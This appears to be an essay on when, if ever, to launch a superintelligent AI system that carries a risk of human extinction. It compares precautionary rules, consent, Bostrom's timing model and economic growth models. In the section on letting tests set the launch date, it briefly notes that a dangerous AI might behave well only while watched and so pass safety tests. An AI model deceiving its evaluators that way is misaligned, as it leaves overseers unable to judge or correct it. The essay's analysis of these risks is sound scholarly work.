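| Wait, then launch whatever the tests find | 0.95 × 90 − 0.05 × 1,000 | 35.5 |
| Wait, then launch only if the tests find no danger | 0.95 × 90 − 0.01 × 1,000 | 75.5 |

The five-year wait reduces the risk from 5 to 1 percent here without making any system safer, because the company discards most of the fatal ones. Being able to cancel is worth 40 units, the difference between the last two plans. If the tests also wrongly rejected one safe system in ten, the careful plan would still be worth about 67. But a company that waits and then launches whatever the tests show does worse than one that launches at once. In this example, a pause is worthwhile only if people learn something from it and are prepared to act on bad news.

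Sunstein bases a separate precautionary principle on this idea. Under it, regulators should pay to keep the option of preventing a harm later when the harm is irreversible and they know little about it. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) describes this payment as a premium for keeping things as they are while new information arrives. American guidance for regulators long recommended deferring a decision when data were lacking, but warned that delay has drawbacks too. Sunstein points out that officials often cannot calculate whether a delay is worthwhile, because they lack the information they are waiting for. Waiting is also not fully reversible, since people who die in those five years cannot be brought back. The company loses its option if someone else launches a similar system first.

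### The proactionary principle

Max More, the futurist who had told Joy that relinquishment was unworkable, proposed a "proactionary principle" in the mid-2000s to replace the precautionary principle. He starts from the value of people's freedom to innovate and puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology. He says they should judge its risks by the available science and not by popular fear, count the benefits that the restriction would prevent, and keep the restriction in proportion to the danger.

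People learn a great deal about a technology by using it, and a society that demanded proof of safety in advance would never find out many of the things it needs to know. But people can learn from their mistakes only if someone survives them. More's demand for proportion also counts against a hasty launch, because a 5 percent chance of extinction could justify a five-year delay under his principle too.

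The burden of proof matters more when people disagree about the risk. If informed estimates run from 0.1 to 20 percent, neither the company nor its critics can prove whether the system is safe. On the same evidence, the Wingspread rule would then stop the launch and More's would allow it.

### Who may take the risk?

All these rules treat the choice as if one person were deciding for everyone. A patient may accept a dangerous operation, but a surgeon may not operate on a patient who has not agreed, even if the odds are good. A company that launches the system is in the surgeon's position, because it risks the lives of 8 billion people without asking them.

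People impose risks on one another without asking. Every driver endangers pedestrians, for example, but the risk from one driver is tiny, most people benefit from road transport, voters can change the traffic laws, and victims can sue. Extinction would leave no one to sue or to change the law. Requiring everyone's consent would not work either, because it would let one frightened person stop the launch, or one dying person who wanted the new medicines stop the delay.

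When people cannot be asked how they feel about risk, Buchak suggests presuming that they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be, and taking a risk on their behalf only if every reasonable person would take it. She had future generations and climate change in mind, but the rule also applies to the company. It would clearly count against launching now, and it could well rule out the launch at 1 percent. Its weakness is that it gives more weight to a healthy person who does not want the launch than to a terminally ill person who might reasonably want it.

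The risks that societies already accept are another guide to what people would agree to. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is wholly out of line with those risks. The nuclear industry, for example, takes strict measures against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. By that standard, a 1 percent chance is also far too high. They concede that the halt they want would have drawbacks, including lost benefits and costs to industry and financial markets.

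Polls are the most direct evidence of what people want, but so far they are not very informative. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until it has "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agree that it will be safe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the institute's polling 64 percent of Americans believed that superintelligence "should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable". That is the paper's wording, not the survey question, and two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the institute.

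Roussel and colleagues add that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborates the finding. But that poll, from May 2023, was on a different question, whether AI posed risks to humanity, and 61 percent thought it did. They also cite a YouGov poll from the same year, in which 43 percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. None of these results shows what odds people would accept, or how long they would wait for the benefits. Someone who wants superintelligence to be "demonstrably safe" might reject a 1 percent risk, or might think five years of careful work was enough to show it was safe. The results also cover only Americans, who are about 4 percent of the people at risk.

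### Acting early, acting late and recovering

Governments have to choose a rule before they know how large the danger is. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and some thirty countries support, called this problem the "evidence dilemma" in its first edition, in January 2025. If governments act early on thin evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for good evidence, they may leave society unprepared or be too late to act.

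How much evidence a government needs before acting depends on how much harm would come from acting needlessly and from failing to act. Suppose a five-year delay would lead to 50 million deaths but remove a danger that otherwise kills all 8 billion people. The delay then saves lives in expectation if the chance that the danger is real exceeds 50 million divided by 8 billion, or about 0.6 percent. Governments that follow this rule should expect most of their alarms to be false. Each false alarm makes people less willing to heed the next, so the rule is hard to sustain politically.

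It is also hard to tell which alarms were false. More than 30,000 people eventually signed a March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Developers went ahead and humanity survived. But if a launch carried a 5 percent risk of ending humanity, we would still have a 95 percent chance of surviving it, so surviving one launch is weak evidence that there was no danger.

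In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose a different approach, which is to focus on resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, giving people time to adapt. They regard catastrophe from misaligned superintelligence as a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is above zero. The measures they favour include stronger defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, reporting of AI incidents and protection for whistleblowers. They oppose trying to confine powerful AI to a few trusted developers, because this would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if the controls failed.

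Resilience benefits people even if AI turns out to be harmless. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, Howell (2024) makes the related point that regulators cannot prevent harms nobody can foresee, and that some harm is inevitable while society learns. This approach is sensible for fraud or faulty software, but nobody recovers from extinction, so resilience helps against it only by stopping a smaller disaster from growing.

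If better defences halved the 5 percent risk without any delay, they would avoid 200 million expected deaths. The five-year delay would avoid 320 million, but 50 million people would die whom the system could have saved. The delay is still better, with a net saving of 270 million lives. The defences would be the better choice if the system would save more than 24 million lives a year. The company could also wait while others build the defences, which could make the launch even safer.

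### Where the rules part

The table shows what each rule implies if the system would save 10 million lives a year and people accept the risk figures.

| Rule | Launch now, at 5 percent? | Launch in five years, at 1 percent? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | No | Yes |
| Buchak's weighting, with squared probabilities | No | Yes |
| Strong precautionary principle | No | No, but refusing is also forbidden |
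| Maximin, if Rawls's conditions hold | No | No |
| Ban on any risk of ruin | No | No |
| Option value | No | Only if tests find no danger |
| Proactionary principle | Probably not | Yes |

None of the rules supports launching today. Someone could defend launching by claiming that the benefits are several times larger, that the danger is far smaller than 5 percent, or that five years of work would not reduce the danger. These are claims about facts, and choosing a different rule of caution would not settle them.

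The rules disagree about whether anyone may ever launch a system that still has a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction. Whether refusing to launch makes extinction less likely depends on how safe humanity would be without the system. If other dangers carry a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction each year and the system would remove them, then after about ten years without it, humanity would have faced as much risk as the launch posed. If the system would not reduce those dangers, refusing is safer, and the only reason to launch is its benefit to the people who survive.

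## What does waiting cost the people alive now?

About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year. If superintelligence could cure most of what kills them, millions more people would die if it were delayed by even a few months. In a working paper on the timing of superintelligence, which began to circulate in February 2026, Bostrom asks how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking to end those deaths. He takes the person-affecting view, judging an outcome only by how it affects people who exist or will exist anyway, and leaves future generations for later work.

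Bostrom's comparison with a heart patient fits this view well. The patient wants to know how dangerous the operation is today, whether surgeons are getting better, and how long and how well he could live afterwards. Bostrom represents each of these with a number.

### Launch now or never

Bostrom's simplest case allows only two choices, launching superintelligence today or never launching it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence, because life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30. He also assumes that medicine developed with superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. Such a person has about a 0.07 percent chance of dying each year, mostly from accidents and other external causes. If that chance never rose with age, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

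Let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds whenever x is below about 97 percent. If life after the launch were also twice as good as life now, the limit would be 98.6 percent.

These limits depend on superintelligence curing ageing. If it just raised people's remaining years from 40 to 60, launching it would be worthwhile only if (1 − x) × 60 exceeded 40, which means the risk x must be below one third.

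Nobody knows whether superintelligence would cure ageing, but doubt about the cure lowers the acceptable risk less than one might expect. If a successful launch had only a 1 percent chance of bringing the 1,400 years, and people otherwise lived out their 40, the average after a successful launch would be 53.6 years. By this method, a 25 percent risk of killing everyone would still be worth taking. Many people would conclude that the method is flawed. It counts 1,400 years as exactly 35 times as good as 40, so a small chance of a very long life can outweigh a large chance of losing an ordinary one.

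Bostrom notes that x is the chance of extinction, not of misalignment. A misaligned superintelligence might leave some or all people alive, so he thinks the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher still. But survivors might also live in conditions worse than death, as several readers pointed out on LessWrong, a forum where he posted the paper. The calculation does not include such outcomes.

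### How long is it worth waiting?

People can launch intelligent machines today, later or never. If safety work makes a launch less dangerous every year, they can wait for the risk to fall, although some of them will die in the meantime.

A simplified version of Bostrom's model shows how these two effects balance. It ignores the value of the years people live while they wait and looks only at their chance of living to see a successful launch. Let m be the yearly chance of dying, k the rate at which safety work reduces the risk, and p the risk that remains. Another year of waiting costs people m × (1 − p), because some who would have survived a launch now die before it happens. It gains them k × p, the amount by which the launch becomes safer. They should wait as long as the gain is larger, and launch when the two are equal, which happens when

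p = m / (m + k)

People have 40 years left on average, so Bostrom sets m, the yearly chance of dying before the launch, at 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent. If safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to 2.5 / 12.5, or 20 percent. At that point, waiting another year would lower a person's chance of living through the launch by 2 percentage points because they might die first, and raise it by 2 because the launch would be safer. If the risk starts at 50 percent, reaching 20 percent takes about nine years. Bostrom's full formula also counts the years lived before the launch and the small yearly chance of dying after it, but this lowers the threshold only to about 19 percent.

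The longest waits come when safety work is fairly slow. If it removes half the remaining risk every year, a starting risk of 50 percent justifies a wait of only 3.9 years, because the work is soon done. If it removes only 1 percent a year, people should launch at once, because waiting would barely reduce the risk. At a starting risk of 5 percent, they should launch at once even if safety work removes 10 percent a year.

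The figure of 2.5 percent overstates how many people would die during a wait. In a world of 8 billion people it would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual number. Bostrom gets it by spreading each person's risk of death evenly over time, but most people alive today are young enough that they are unlikely to die soon. If we use the actual death rate of about 0.8 percent a year, the threshold in the example falls from 20 percent to about 7 percent, and the wait grows from nine years to about 19. The best answer lies between these two results, because the people now alive would become more likely to die as they aged.

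The same assumption determines when the company should launch its system, which has a 5 percent chance of causing extinction that five years of work would reduce to 1 percent. If the system would cure ageing and 2.5 percent of people died each year, the company should launch today. At the actual death rate, it should wait a little over two years.

### What if people care less about the distant future?

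Most of the 1,400 years lie centuries away, and many people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. Bostrom therefore tries discounting future years by 3 percent annually. At that rate, an expected 1,400 years are worth about as much as 33 years counted in full, and an expected 40 years are worth about 18. The highest acceptable risk in the launch-or-never case falls from 97 percent to about 44 percent, so the higher figure depends heavily on counting distant years as much as near ones.

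Discounting usually favours a later launch, because it reduces the value of the long-term benefits more than it reduces the weight given to dying soon. But if life after the launch would be much better than life now, impatience becomes a reason to launch sooner. A better future also makes people willing to accept more risk, but only up to a point, because it gives them more reason to make sure they reach it. If safety work removes 10 percent of the risk each year and people discount the future at 3 percent a year, even an infinitely good future would not justify launching while the risk was above about a third.

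Bostrom also allows for people's dislike of gambling with their lives. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled the rest of their life or killed them immediately. He represents this dislike by making each extra year worth less than the one before, using a value from health economics studies. The table gives the best wait when launching today carries a 50 percent risk. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

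| Assumption added | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only length of life counts | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 3% yearly discount | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life is twice as good after launch | Launch now | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Dislike of risk | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

The assumptions matter most when safety work is slow. In the first column, the best wait ranges from zero to 29 years, depending on preferences that reasonable people differ on. When safety work is fast, the best wait is between three and four years in all four versions.

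A short wait does not mean the launch is safe. Under all four assumptions, with risk falling 10 percent a year, people should launch when the chance of killing everyone is still 20.6 percent. Bostrom also assumes a rather weak dislike of risk. Someone with these preferences would refuse the coin flip but accept a 39 percent chance of dying today in return for doubling the rest of their life. Many people would surely refuse that as well, and the right wait for them would be longer.

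### The old and the young

The best launch date for an individual can differ from the best date for the average person. Suppose safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year. Under the simplified formula, someone with a 5 percent chance of dying each year, roughly that of an 80-year-old in a rich country, should accept a launch once the risk falls to about 33 percent. A healthy 20-year-old, whose yearly chance of dying is 0.07 percent, should prefer to wait until the risk falls to 0.7 percent, though this threshold will rise as they get older.

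Poor people may also have less to lose from an early launch and more to gain. Bostrom considers prioritarianism, the view that society should give extra weight to the interests of people who are worse off. If the old, the sick and the poor count for more, the best launch date is earlier. People in rich countries have more years left on average, he argues, because they live so much longer, so the younger populations of poor countries don't give the poor more reason to wait.

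A prioritarian could instead hold that about 70 years is a full life, and that dying before then is a misfortune in a way that dying later is not. The young would then have the most to lose, and the launch should come much later. Bostrom thinks this view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often accompany it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study shows that very old people value the time they have left, but it provides little evidence about whether a thousand extra years for them could make up for a serious risk to a child's first 70.

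An 80-year-old may want a later launch for the sake of a grandchild. Bostrom answers that the grandchild may want an earlier one for the sake of the grandparent, and he expects these wishes roughly to cancel out. That may be true among people alive now, but those who hope for future grandchildren also have a reason to wait.

### Hurry to AGI, then pause

In the model so far, people could launch superintelligence today, and safety work is equally productive at any time. Bostrom then divides the wait into two phases. The first lasts until AGI exists, and the second is a deliberate pause before its full release. He expects safety work to go much faster at the start of the pause, because researchers will have the system itself to test under controlled conditions and to help with their research. He expects progress to slow again after they have solved the easier problems.

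In one of his scenarios, AGI is available immediately. Safety work removes risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first three and a half months, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 percent a year for five more years, and 2 percent a year after that. If the starting risk is 50 percent, it falls to about 35 percent after three and a half months and about 26 percent a year later. Five more years would only bring it down to about 20 percent. Assuming discounting, a better life after launch and some risk aversion, the best choice is to launch after 1.3 years. The best pause would be three and a half months if the starting risk were 5 percent, and 6.3 years if it were 80 percent.

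Bostrom next assumes that people can choose how soon AGI arrives. Because safety work is most productive once the system exists, it can be better to reach that stage early and then pause before launch, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose AGI would normally take ten years to build, the starting risk is 50 percent, and safety work removes 5 percent of it a year until AGI is built. The best plan is then to build AGI as soon as possible, pause for 1.3 years and launch 8.7 years earlier than AGI would otherwise have arrived.

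In this scenario, people who hurry launch at a risk of 26 percent, whereas those who let AGI take its ten years and then pause for 1.3 years launch at about 16 percent. Whether hurrying is worth the extra risk depends again on how many people die in the meantime. If 2.5 percent die each year, someone alive at the early launch date has a 74 percent chance of surviving a launch then, but only about a 66 percent chance of both living until a launch ten years later and surviving it. At the actual death rate of 0.8 percent, their chance with the later launch is about 78 percent, so waiting is better for them. Someone who discounts the future and expects a much better life after the launch might still prefer to hurry.

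The advice also depends on the burst of progress at the start of the pause, which Bostrom assumes and nobody has measured. His guess is reasonable, since engineers usually learn more from a machine than from plans for one. But he also assumes that developers can stop once they have built AGI, which may be hard after they have raced to build it.

A different model supports nearly the opposite advice. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares pauses that begin at different points in a period of rapid AI progress. Under its standard assumptions, a month's pause is worth most at the beginning, is worth less the later it starts, and does more harm than good from about the sixteenth month. By then the existing AI system is dangerous, so pausing leaves people exposed to it, and new safety knowledge has less future risk to reduce. If the developer moves computing power from building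 stronger systems into safety research during the pause, the first month is worth more than twice as much.

The two models make different assumptions about how much safety research gains from stronger systems to study. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* acknowledges that a late pause can be the better one if those systems make the research productive enough. The models also make different assumptions about danger during a pause. Bostrom's main scenarios leave the death rate unchanged while people hold back a finished AGI. He expects that any sudden change at that stage would probably be for the worse, for example because weaker AI systems had helped someone make a biological weapon. When he doubles the death rate during the pause, the best pause for a starting risk of 80 percent shrinks from 6.3 years to 2.6.

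A medical breakthrough would instead strengthen the case for waiting. If people became confident that treatments available within five years would slow ageing by 90 percent, Bostrom thinks it could make sense to postpone AGI for 50 years. Most people alive now could expect to live that long, and the delay would harm them less than a ten-year delay would today. Some LessWrong readers complained that the paper doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. This omission matters because better medicine is the obvious alternative for someone who wants to live longer without risking everyone's life. Ordinary research into ageing, or AI built only for medicine, might provide part of the benefit.

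### Letting tests set the date

All these plans fix the length of the pause in advance, but during a pause people can also find out how dangerous the system is. In Bostrom's version with tests, the risk of catastrophe when AGI first exists is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Researchers run a test each time their work has removed another fifth of the remaining risk. A system's chance of failing a test equals its current chance of causing catastrophe.

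By the time of the first test, the average of the seven possible risks has fallen from 50 to 40 percent. A pass lowers this estimate to about 24 percent, and a failure raises it to about 64 percent. Each later result changes the estimate again, so the sensible plan is now a rule for responding to results instead of a fixed date.

In the scenario where AGI is available immediately, a system that began with a 1 percent risk would, with testing, launch after 1.4 years on average, and one that began at 99 percent after 8.9 years. Without tests, the best single launch time for all seven systems would be after 3.9 years. Testing lengthens the average wait to about five years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In a similar scenario with faster safety work, testing shortens the average wait by two years and slightly raises the risk at launch, because people no longer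 hold back systems that keep passing the tests.

These improvements are small because the tests are crude. They can pick out a terrible system but cannot reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. Bostrom also assumes that no system can fool the tests, but a real system might behave well only while it was being watched, and then the most dangerous systems could be among those that pass.

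### What the calculation leaves out

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the main influences on his thinking about AI, was dismayed by the paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it considers only people alive now, although Bostrom helped found the school of thought that stresses the vast number of people who may live in the future. Bostrom says he is merely exploring one perspective. Häggström calls this statement a "deniability clause", and thinks researchers are responsible for which questions they choose to answer first.

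Bostrom told critics on LessWrong that he would not claim the person-affecting view is correct, or endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers make progress by working out what each part implies. This is a fair defence of the research, since governments do give most of their attention to people already living. It is a weaker defence of the paper's unqualified claim that surgery is the right comparison and Russian roulette the wrong one. That claim is true only if the end of humanity is no worse than the deaths of the people alive at the time.

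Living people may also disagree with that. Häggström points out that the paper measures how long and how well people live, but that people may want something else. He suspects that the average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He offers no survey, but the guess is plausible. Launching anyway, on the grounds that people are confused about their own interests, would be a form of paternalism that he rejects.

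Readers on LessWrong made a similar point, that people want their children to flourish, the world to continue, and their surroundings to be understandable. Bostrom agreed. He said that AI could help people understand the world, which already baffles most of them, and that the wish for humanity to survive belongs in the separate analysis he had put off. But people alive today have that wish, so it should count even in a study confined to them.

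Concern for later generations makes a large difference. One reader reprogrammed the basic model and assumed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, they could then wait about 20 years instead of the nine that would be best for themselves alone, and the risk at launch would be about 6 percent instead of 19. Near the date that is best for themselves, waiting longer reduces each person's life expectancy fairly little and makes everyone much safer.

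Another reader asked what would have happened if every past generation had reasoned this way. People have always been dying, so each generation would have had a reason to risk everything for even a faint hope of immortality, and humanity might not have lasted. This objection only partly applies to Bostrom's more elaborate versions of the argument. If people discount the future by 3 percent a year, a 10 percent chance of curing ageing justifies a risk of about 7 percent, compared with 77 percent without discounting.

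Häggström also objects that the paper never mentions consent. He proposes requiring the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, because requiring everyone's would amount to a ban. Bostrom told a reader with a similar worry that one can work out the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it, just as a doctor can explain the odds and leave the decision to the patient. That is true, but the old and the young would want different dates, and calculating the average doesn't give a 20-year-old a reason to accept the risk that suits her grandfather.

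Despite his slogan, Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, because nobody controls the date and a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. He also worries that a pause might never end, because people might decide every year that it is still too soon. Even without such procrastination, the people in charge would usbe neither very old nor very ill, so each new set of leaders could have its own reasons to wait. When a critic predicted that others would quote the paper as a general argument for speeding up, whatever its caveats, Bostrom replied that this was plausible.

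## How do economic growth and future generations change the answer?

Bostrom's 2026 paper leaves future generations for later work, but he had already weighed their interests against the losses from delay in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). That paper begins with stars that burn while nobody uses their energy. An advanced civilisation could use it to support an enormous number of people, so each year before humanity reaches that stage is a year in which those people do not live.

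Bostrom's estimate covers the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, which he takes to contain about 10¹³ stars. If each star supported 10 billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once, and every second of delay would forgo more than 10 trillion possible lives. The loss is far larger if computers can run human minds. Bostrom supposes that engineers could get 10⁴² computer operations a second from one star's energy and that simulating a brain takes about 10¹⁷, so each second of delay would forgo roughly 10²⁹ possible lives.

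Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, even though this looks like an argument for hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the future lasts one billion years and each year is worth the same, a year's delay loses a billionth of the total value. One percentage point of extinction risk reduces the expected value by a hundredth of that total, as much as 10 million years of delay. The number of lives per second doesn't affect this comparison, because it multiplies both losses. Someone who finds simulated minds absurd therefore gets the same answer, provided they accept that the future could be that long and that good.

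For people who care only about the living, the 2003 paper gives speed more weight, as the 2026 paper does.

### How long should humanity wait?

The simplified rule from the 2026 model, to launch when the remaining risk has fallen to m / (m + k), also works for humanity as a whole. The rate of safety progress, k, stays the same, but m becomes the yearly chance of extinction from everything else. A common choice is 0.1 percent, which the economist Nicholas Stern used in his review of the economics of climate change. Stern assumed this figure and did not measure it. If safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, humanity should launch at

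0.1 / (0.1 + 10) ≈ 1 percent

If the risk starts at 50 percent, it takes about 39 years to fall to 1 percent. When only living people counted, the answer was a 20 percent risk after nine years.

The answer changes so much because a death from cancer during the wait ends one person's chance of a longer life but not humanity's future. Only extinction would end that future, and at these figures extinction is 25 times less likely in a given year than an individual's death.

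| Launch after | Risk of the launch | Chance that humanity survives both the wait and the launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 50% | 50% |
| 9 years | 20% | 79% |
| 39 years | 1% | 95% |
| 100 years | Almost 0 | 90% |

During the 30-year wait from year 9 to year 39, about 1.9 billion people would die at today's rate, and superintelligence might have saved most of them. The wait also raises humanity's chance of survival by 16 percentage points, which amounts to about 1.3 billion expected lives among the 8 billion people then alive. On those numbers alone the extra wait does more harm than good, but counting future generations reverses that conclusion.

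Even a little concern for future generations is enough to favor waiting. If 10 billion people could live on Earth at any time for a billion years, about 10¹⁷ people have yet to live. Someone who gave each of them a thousandth of the weight of a living person would still choose to wait about 39 years.

Larger dangers from other sources shorten the wait. If they carry a 1 percent chance of extinction each year, humanity should launch superintelligence once its risk has fallen to about 9 percent, after 17 years. A government that cared only about its own survival, and saw a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a war, would also launch at 9 percent, even if humanity should wait until the risk fell to 1 percent. These figures assume that superintelligence would remove the other dangers.

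Slow safety work is a reason to launch sooner if only living people count, but a reason to wait longer if future generations count too. If the work removes only 1 percent of the risk each year, the best choice for living people is to launch at once, while the impersonal calculation, which includes future generations, favors waiting about 170 years. No government could credibly promise a pause that long, so the impersonal calculation gives a strong reason to speed up safety research.

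### What are riches worth?

The calculation so far counts survival and ignores how well people live. The Stanford economist Charles Jones adds prosperity in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He imagines a planner who chooses how many years to run a powerful AI. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. Jones says he made up the risk figure to illustrate the trade-off.

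The planner's choice depends on how much a year of life is worth. Economists estimate about $250,000, based on what Americans pay to avoid small risks of death. That is roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000, so a 1 percent chance of losing a year of life is as bad as losing about 6 percent of a year's consumption. The AI brings a gain of 10 percent, so she should run it. If the risk were 2 percent a year, the loss would be about 12 percent, and she should never switch it on.

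As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. The planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, the planner runs the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times as rich, and accepts a one in three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, she stops after four and a half years, when people are 57 percent richer and the total risk has reached 4 percent. In this second case, well-being has a ceiling. If being dead counts as 0 and an average American life today as 6, unlimited wealth would bring people only to 7.

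Jones then considers a single gamble in which AI either kills everyone at once or raises economic growth from 2 to 10 percent a year. In some versions, the good outcome also halves the yearly death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. In an extreme version, it makes everyone infinitely rich immediately. The table gives the highest risk of extinction the planner should accept.

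| How much each doubling of consumption adds | Fast growth | Fast growth and longer lives | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost as much as the last | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Half as much | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| A quarter as much | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Most economists who study such questions assume that extra consumption loses value faster than in the first row. In the other two rows, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because people already have close to the most value they can get from consumption, and ordinary growth would bring them closer. Longer lives justify much more risk, because in the model extra years don't lose value as extra consumption does. So the economic case for taking a large risk depends mainly on medicine, as Bostrom's case does.

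Jones's planner is an American. Under the assumption in the middle row, someone who consumes half as much would value a year of life at only two and a half times their consumption, and would run the AI even at a 2 percent yearly risk. Most people in the world consume even less, so a planner who represented them all might accept more risk than the table's limits. But Jones treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. He acknowledges that many people would disagree, and that counting extinction as worse could lower the limits.

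In this model, giving the future more weight can raise the limit as well as lower it. With infinite wealth and no change in lifespans, the limit in the middle row falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent because more is at stake. If AI also lengthens lives, the limit rises from 30 to 91 percent. This is because future people would live longer too, and since Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, the population would grow faster forever. In his simpler example, the same number of people are born every year but live twice as long. The population doubles, and a utilitarian would accept up to a 50 percent chance of extinction to achieve that.

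These high limits hold only if the choice is now or never. If people could cure ageing in another century by safer means, future generations would lose almost nothing if the gamble were refused, and Bostrom's argument from 2003 would apply again. Jones leaves out the option of waiting while the risk falls, which Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) adds. The original results contained a programming error that made the code stop at the best answer among similar options and miss better ones. The August 2025 correction found that a pause was best in some cases.

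More recent models estimate how much people should pay to reduce the risk. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the minister and economist Andrew Leigh, reports Jones's results from 2025. In some versions of Jones's model, spending 1 percent of national income each year is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight. In the main version, which also counts only the living, the worthwhile amount is above 8 percent. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of its income to limit deaths from COVID.

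Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a stricter conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)*, revised in April 2026. If nobody can reduce the extinction risk to zero, the planner in their model may prefer not to build AI that outperforms people at all economically valuable work. They say only well-being with no upper limit would overturn this result. Judging by Jones's table, much longer lives might also overturn it.

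### Can faster growth make humanity safer?

Jones's planner accepts risk in exchange for prosperity. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that there is often no such tradeoff, because faster growth can also reduce the total risk. Philip Trammell is an economist. Leopold Aschenbrenner began the work as a student and now runs an investment firm called Situational Awareness.

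In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic model, the yearly danger depends on which technologies exist. Suppose humanity must pass through a stage when it can destroy itself but cannot yet protect itself, and that the danger during this stage is 0.2 percent a year. If the stage lasts 100 years, the total risk is 18 percent. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the risk is about 9.5 percent. If technology stops advancing halfway through the stage, the danger continues every year and catastrophe eventually becomes almost certain. Going back to earlier technology would not help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returned the world to 1924, which might be safer for a while but would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

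This gives people reason to hurry only if the future will be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think it may be, because poor societies accept dangerous technologies for the sake of consumption, while rich ones can afford to give up some consumption for protection. The danger would then rise and later fall as societies grow richer, as pollution has in some countries. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve. In their model, humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if extra consumption loses value faster than it does in Jones's 55-fold case.

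In their example, the risk is 0.1 percent a year today and begins to fall in about 25 years. Humanity has a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. Suddenly gaining the technology of ten years from now would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. A ten-year delay therefore does much less harm in this example than Aschenbrenner suggested in an early draft, where he warned that even short-term stagnation could substantially curtail humanity's future.

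If the ten-year leap came from AI and carried a one-off risk of more than about 1.1 percent, it would make humanity less safe overall. Many forecasts of the risk from superintelligence are higher than that.

### When speed does not help

Trammell and Aschenbrenner discuss such one-off risks separately. Suppose progress requires ten experiments, each with a 1 percent chance of ending humanity. The total risk is 9.6 percent whether people run them over ten years or a hundred. Stopping for good after five would reduce it to 4.9 percent.

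The pace does matter if experiments affect one another. Running several at once may be more dangerous than running them in turn, for instance if a second accident happens while people are still dealing with the first. But one safety measure may also cover many experiments. Testing sewage for new diseases works equally well however many laboratories might leak, so if the experiments were done faster, society could pay for testing over a shorter dangerous period. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a good policy response of this kind can make acceleration safer even when the risks are one-off, but they warn that other plausible models would probably give different results.

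Their main models leave out the benefit of waiting that the stopping rule depends on, which is that another year of study can make a given experiment safer. If a year of safety research would cut the risk of a launch from 20 to 18 percent, that 2-point reduction is about twenty times the 0.1 percent background risk humanity faces during that year.

They also assume that all technologies speed up together. If only the dangerous technology accelerates while protective measures improve at the same pace as before, the paper shows that the acceleration can doom a civilization that might otherwise have survived. Leigh thinks economies tend toward this imbalance, because companies profit from new capabilities while the benefits of protection go largely to others. By the same reasoning, pausing only AI is much safer than general stagnation, because research on vaccines and disease detection can continue.

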